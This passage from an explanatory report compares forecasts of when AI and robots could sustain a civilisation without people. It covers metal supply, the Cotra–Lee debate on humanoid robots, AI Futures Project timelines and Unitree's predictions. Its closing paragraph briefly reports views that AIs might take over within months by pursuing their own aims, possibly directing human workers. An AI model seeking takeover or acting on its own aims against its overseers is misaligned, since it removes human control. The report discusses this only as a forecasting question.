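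Metals are a smaller problem, at least at first. As miners use up the best ore, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that mining copper would need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and mining iron about one and a half times as much. Mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year.

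Copper would become a serious constraint if growth continued. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. Below about 0.1%, the metal is mostly held within ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Miners produce about 23 million tonnes a year from known reserves of 980 million. If production doubled every year, those reserves would run out in about five years, and all identified deposits about a year later.

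Davidson argues that people have always found new deposits or substitutes when a material became expensive, and sees no reason for this to stop once robots can help search. Aluminium, which is far more abundant than copper, can already replace it in the windings of motors and transformers. This makes them about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable for most industrial uses.

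## Expert forecasts and why they differ

The growth models start when machines can do every necessary job. Forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be, and their dates are often for different milestones.

In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee forecast self-sufficient AI itself. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it will never exist. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would imply at least 6.7% a year, and Lee's at most about 0.5% a year for the first 20 years.

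### Why Lee expects it to take decades

Lee's general reason is that physical machines take longer to spread than people expect, himself included. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, though Lee knows of no hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that they were held back by the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the need for people to maintain them, and thin profit margins.

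Humanoids are much harder to build than boxes on wheels. Lee thinks that today's models lack two things:

- They can't handle objects nearly as well as a person. Like Brooks, Lee stresses the human hand's sense of touch.
- They aren't durable or efficient enough. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

Even after someone builds a prototype with all the important abilities of a human body, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable copies.

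He also doubts that most companies will want humanoids. A simple machine bolted to the floor may do 90% of a task more cheaply, as long as a person sets a box of parts next to it. Companies could automate 95 to 99% of a job this way and hire more people for the rest as production grows, so AI would still depend on people.

### Why Cotra expects it within ten years

Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She agrees that these robots aren't very useful, but thinks the main reason is poor AI rather than poor bodies, and believes the same was true of self-driving cars. Production is already growing, and if she is right, better AI would make existing bodies much more useful.

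Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern as mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess, each with its own method. Language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of text. Factory robots resemble the early programs, and self-driving cars are more flexible but still only drive. She thinks broad training will produce robots that can learn mining, construction and repair together.

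She also argued that anyone who could automate chip plants would have a strong financial reason to do it, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable but wasn't sure that a lack of workers was limiting production. Most routine tasks in a chip plant are probably automated already, and the shortage may be of people who know one particular machine and will work the night shift.

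Finally, Cotra thinks the first self-sufficient AI may use machines unlike today's robots. Highly intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability.

### Where the two part

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee seems to be about whether robot hardware will be durable enough, and not mainly about AI software or how quickly factories can expand. Lee has written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Cotra asked him to imagine that everyone accepted a robot body as equal to a human one and that production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that such growth is very predictable once it has started, but said it wouldn't help if an elbow motor wore out every week.

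Cotra and Lee disagree about how much a very capable AI would speed up the work on hardware. Cotra expects it to make good use of imperfect bodies and to solve the remaining problems quickly. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that the solution might require a different kind of technology and take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

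Robot tests give each view some support. Robot arms became far more capable when testers switched to GPT-6 Astra, as Cotra's view predicts. But NEO was slow and unsteady even with a person controlling it, and robots' hands and forearms still tend to break. Better AI could therefore make robots useful well before they are durable enough to maintain a civilisation without people.

If no self-sufficient AI exists in 2036, that would only modestly favor Lee's forecast over Cotra's, because Lee considered that outcome only about twice as likely as Cotra did. Both named signs that could appear sooner. Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work of making chips and generating power. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is cost,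 which usually falls as manufacturers gain experience.

Lee would move towards Cotra's view if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if their hands remained poor. With enough cheap, reliable robots, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would move him away from Cotra's view, because it would suggest that companies were still pairing specialised machines with people.

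### Dates for AI that matches experts

The best-known recent forecasts cover only cognitive work. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in April 2025. It has since revised its dates several times, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
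|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Eli Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all six authors think this likely) |

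An automated coder is an AI system so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman coder must meet a stricter version of this standard. A superhuman AI researcher is one so capable that a company would rather rely only on AI systems for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is harder to achieve than automated coding, yet the November forecast places it earlier than the April forecast placed automated coding.

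The December 2025 delay came mostly from changes to the model. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of the five added years came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. The earlier model had wrongly assumed that software research wouldn't get harder as the easy ideas ran out. Another year came from recognising that research requires computing power for experiments, not just labour, which was also part of Sanders's argument against rapid self-improvement.

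一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports the model's typical dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to limits on power, data centres and chips. The forecasters themselves, however, attribute only about one year of the five-year delay to slower growth in computing power and staff.

By April, METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This revision was a matter of judgement, and it shows how much the forecast dates depend on guesses about what a benchmark score means.

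The November revision rests mainly on one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

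METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI's share were 80% throughout that range, its contribution would be between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold, and the lower figure would be a much weaker reason to move the date. However, the forecasters also got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 from simpler methods, which extended recent trends in researchers' reported productivity, in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated and in the quality of AI's research judgement.

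Other close observers are somewhat less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

None of these dates is for robots. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The December model left out hardware research, hardware manufacturing and the automation of the wider economy. Lifland accepted that these take longer to get going than software research, but thought a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. The group's forecasts therefore give a possible starting date for the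 period Cotra and Lee disagree about, but do not settle how long the remaining steps would take.

### What robot makers predict

Robot makers often talk about a "ChatGPT moment", when robots would suddenly become useful to ordinary people. Wang Xingxing, the founder and chief executive of Unitree, defines it as a robot completing about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, given only spoken or written instructions. He has predicted when it will happen many times, so others can compare his dates.

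In April 2024, Unitree's CEO expected at least one company to have a general-purpose AI model for robots by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. By then, several companies had broadly trained robot models, but none met his later test. In August 2025, he said the industry seemed to be one to three years away from its ChatGPT moment (Bloomberg's *Humanoid Robots Still Lack AI Technology, Unitree CEO Says* (2025)). In July 2026, TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026) gave an estimate of two to three years at the earliest. The earliest date moved from August 2026 to mid-2028 in less than a year.

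Reports of Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing's speech on 20 August 2026 seem to conflict because some give only part of his forecast for a software breakthrough in humanoid robots. The Jerusalem Post's *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, a Reuters story, gives the whole range of two to three years if things go well and five to ten at the latest. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) gives only the two to three years, under ideal conditions. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026), published in October, says only that in August he had thought it could take a decade. Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树科技王兴兴：机器人走进家庭最快二至三年* (2026) has the same numbers as the Reuters story, but applies them to robots entering people's homes rather than to the software breakthrough.

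On 12 October, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Wang shortened his forecast to one or two years and suggested that GPT-7 might solve the problem in 2027. This was about one year shorter than the optimistic end of his August range, a much smaller change than TechRadar's account suggests. Ten days later he gave a range of one to three years, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026).

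His reasons have changed more than his dates. In 2024 he called it a misconception that developers could apply language models like ChatGPT directly to robots. In October 2026 he expected the breakthrough to come from a general-purpose model, and said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing enough in AI" (Feng, in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*).

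Some evidence beyond the tests of Astra on robot arms also supports this change of mind. TechRadar reports that Stanford's Movement Lab used Astra to control a Unitree robot as it cleaned up a kitchen it had never seen or been trained for. Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* reports that in November Wang showed videos of robots painting and playing chess without training for those tasks. The robots mixed pigments and changed the water for their brushes, but Unitree gave no live demonstration.

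Wang still sees a large obstacle in what he calls the last millimetre. A robot may nearly grasp an object and then fail to correct the final small error, partly because it lacks good touch feedback. This fits Astra's trouble with precise placement.

Wang has obvious commercial reasons to be optimistic. Unitree listed its shares the day before his August speech, and they closed 460% above the offer price. In October, the shares traded at about 388 times annual earnings, compared with an industry average of about 40, so investors were counting on enormous growth. Yet Wang said in the August speech that humanoids weren't ready for mass deployment, and Unitree later warned investors about uncertain technology and demand. His commercial interests may affect both his dates and his choice of AI as the obstacle, since Unitree sells robot bodies and has reason not to present them as the problem.

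Other industry forecasts cover a similar period. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, expects that by 2028 robots will perform 70 to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. Wang Qian, the founder of the start-up X Square Robot, thinks a breakthrough could come within about a year. Wang Dong, a co-founder of the chip maker Moore Threads, is more doubtful and points to scarce data and expensive hardware.

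The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies worldwide would have humanoid robots in production-stage manufacturing and supply-chain work by 2028. Gartner and the robot makers could both be right, because a robot can become capable years before many factories use it. Wang himself expects large-scale use to take time and to reach businesses before homes.

Even a robot that met Wang's test would need a lot of help. At 80% reliability, it would fail 100 times in a day of 500 operations. A robot that completed 80% of tasks in four places out of five and none in the fifth would complete 64% of tasks overall. That isn't much higher than the 56% that Figure's Helix 2.5 achieved in unfamiliar homes, although Wang's test covers far more than Helix's three practised chores.

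### Surveys and forecasting sites

Surveys of researchers give much later dates, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics by the research group AI Impacts, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for every human occupation becoming fully automatable. The AI Futures Project cites both figures.

The 69-year gap is hard to defend. If machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Both questions concern what machines could do, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year its likelihood would reach a given level. This suggests that most respondents had no settled forecast. Their answers are also now three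 years old.

In December 2025, a combination of forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Forecasters on such sites can update their answers at any time, but the meaning of "AGI" varies from question to question. One Metaculus question includes a robot assembly test, so someone who expected highly capable software but less capable robots should give it a later date than a question about cognitive work alone.

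### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Several forecasts of AI software now look too late. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050. Davidson's later model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data on them the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

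The AI Futures Project also praises some much older forecasts. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of it by 2028. These dates haven't arrived, so the forecasts look good only to people who already expect AGI around then. The group also praises the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and later moved his date to 2040.

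*AI 2027* can already be checked against events. In April 2026, its authors judged that events were unfolding about 65% as fast as in the scenario. An article in Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. A reply on the site pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. After METR's report, the authors calculated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The change from most disappointing measure to one of the strongest within months is a reason to be cautious about both assessments.

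Forecasts of when machines would be in everyday use have tended to be too early, as with Lee's delivery robots and Christiano's driverless taxis. Robots have sometimes demonstrated skills sooner than expected, as with Holson's household challenges. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a forecaster who underestimates how quickly robots will gain skills may still be too optimistic about when they will be common.

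### The same software forecast, forty years apart

Suppose two people both expect AI to match top experts at all cognitive work in 2030. They can still disagree by decades about self-sufficient AI:

| Stage | Faster forecast | Slower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts at all cognitive work | 2030 | 2030 |
| Robot bodies become good and durable enough | 1 year | 15 years |
| Factories build enough of them | 4 years | 15 years |
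| Robots take over the last human jobs | 1 year | 16 years |
| Self-sufficient AI population | 2036 | 2076 |

The totals match Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, but the stage lengths are only illustrations, except the 15 years for building slower robots, which is the middle of Lee's range. The stages could also overlap, and Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical production at the same time.

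Moving the first row from 2030 to 2028 brings both final dates forward by only two years, so someone can accept the AI Futures Project's latest dates and still agree with Lee. The other rows affect those final dates far more, and they depend on several separate questions.

Experts disagree about whether improving general-purpose models also gives them physical skill. If it does, each improvement in AI makes existing robots more useful, and the period in the second row could be short. Astra's success with robot arms supports this, though Wang's last-millimetre problem remains unsolved. In either case, general-purpose models can't make robots more durable.

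AI could also shorten every later stage by speeding up robotics research. If each stage went three times as fast, the slower forecast's 46 years would shrink to about 15, and its date would move from 2076 to 2045. Unitree is testing a system in which AI writes code, trains a robot's controls, tries them out and learns from the results, though people still check the robot's motion and performance. Some physical tests take a long time no matter how clever the researcher is. For example, running a robot hand nonstop for 8,000 hours to see whether it lasts takes eleven months. An AI could test hundreds of designs at once or wear them out faster, but it would have to check whether the faster test was accurate.

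The forecasts disagree less about factory growth than they might seem to. JPMorgan expects humanoid shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 1.75 million in 2030, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Robot week in China* (2026). If that growth continued, yearly shipments would pass 100 million in 2035 and a billion in 2038. Lee instead doubts whether the robots will be good enough for anyone to want that many.

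Adoption could take longer than manufacturing. Brooks expects hardware to take more than 20 years to spread widely after convincing laboratory demonstrations, whereas Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt automation within a couple of years. Both could be right about different parts of the economy, but a self-sufficient population also needs the parts that adopt slowly, including mines and power lines.

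Many forecasts that seem to conflict concern different end points. Wang's dates are for robots that do what people ask. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do researchers' and office workers' jobs, which doesn't require robots. According to Zvi, Christiano now thinks that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. To do so, they would have to act on their own aims, but they could still depend on people. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society through willing human workers at least a decade before robots could replace them. Someone could, without contradiction, expect capable household robots in 2028, fear an AI takeover before then and agree with Lee that machines will need people until the 2070s.
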